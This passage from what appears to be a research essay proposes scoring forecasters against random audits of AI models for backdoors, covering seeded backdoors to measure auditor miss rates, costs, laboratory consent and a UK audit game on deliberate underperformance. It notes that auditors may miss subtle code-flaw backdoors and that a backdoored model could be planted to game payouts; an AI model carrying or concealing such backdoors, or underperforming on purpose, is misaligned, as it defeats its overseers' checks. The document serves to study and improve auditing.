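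The correction fails if the organiser has the wrong error rate. If auditors miss half of backdoors but the organiser assumes they miss a quarter, a forecaster who believes there is a 40% chance of a backdoor does best to report 27%. Even a correct average rate isn't enough if auditors miss some kinds of backdoor more often than others. Suppose they never find backdoors that put subtle flaws into code, but find most others. A forecaster who knows this does best to report 0% for a model suspected of having that kind of backdoor, however strong the suspicion.

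Organisers can measure the error rates by seeding, or slipping in models that they already know to be backdoored or clean, as in an auditing game. If the auditors find 15 of 20 planted backdoors, the estimated detection rate is 75% (95% confidence interval 51% to 91%). If they raise no alarms on 20 clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. Seeding every suspected kind of backdoor would reveal which kinds auditors always miss, but organisers cannot seed a kind that nobody has thought of. A real attacker may also hide a backdoor better than the organisers did.

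The organiser could also put the seeded models on the forecasters' list and score those forecasts against the known truth, which would test the forecasters on more backdoors. But adding 20 planted backdoors and 20 clean models to the original 200 would raise the base rate from 5% to 12.5%. A well-calibrated 30% in the mixed list would then correspond to only about 14% for an untouched model, and the organiser would need an estimate of the original base rate to make that conversion. Using the seeded models only to test the auditors is simpler, but the organiser would learn less about the forecasters.

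### What a trial on AI models would need

Models with public weights are the easiest place to start, because an auditor can download them without permission. For closed models, laboratories would have to agree before the draw that auditors may examine any model on the list. If laboratories could refuse afterwards, those with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse. Even in SCORE, where nobody had much to hide, teams completed replications of only 164 of the 198 papers they started.

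There are too few leading laboratories to pick some at random for audit, but one laboratory has thousands of training and test runs to sample. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in autumn 2026 could, if their terms allow it, ask staff how likely each of 200 runs is to contain a serious unreported failure, then read the complete records of ten runs chosen at random. Seeding would mean adding invented failures to some of the records. Thefts are harder to check this way. An auditor can examine a random sample of weeks in the access logs only if the laboratory has kept them.

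Secrecy matters mostly before the draw. The organiser should settle which copies of the models will be used before announcing the trial, or someone could upload a harmless-looking model with a backdoor, correctly forecast that it has one and collect 90 times the usual payment. Hanson worried less about such tricks in his scientific markets, since "nature has no insiders or employees", but AI laboratories have both. The auditors shouldn't see the forecasts either, because an auditor who knows that the crowd suspects a model may look harder or settle for weaker evidence.

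The auditors in the UK game on deliberate underperformance had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, ten such audits would cost $48,000, and auditing all 200 models would cost $960,000. Paying 100 forecasters at most $200 each would cost up to $20,000. Testing the auditors on 40 seeded models would cost another $192,000, four times the cost of the ten audits. Automated auditors may therefore be the only affordable way to measure error rates well.

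A market may not be worth the trouble. In the first round of Replication Markets, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, fewer than six per claim. Surveys did nearly as well as markets in the pooled studies, so I would begin by collecting forecasts directly and paying forecasters by the formula above.

AI systems could make forecasts about far more models than people have time to read about, but their record at predicting replication is mixed. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, found that three automated systems reproduced the pattern of human judgments modestly well but could not tell which claims would replicate. Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* describes a later contest for such systems, with results of past replications as training data. In the first round, none of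 ten teams beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. In the second, the best system from each of 15 teams did. Past audits could also serve as training data, but ten random audits would teach a system very little because they typically find at most one backdoor.
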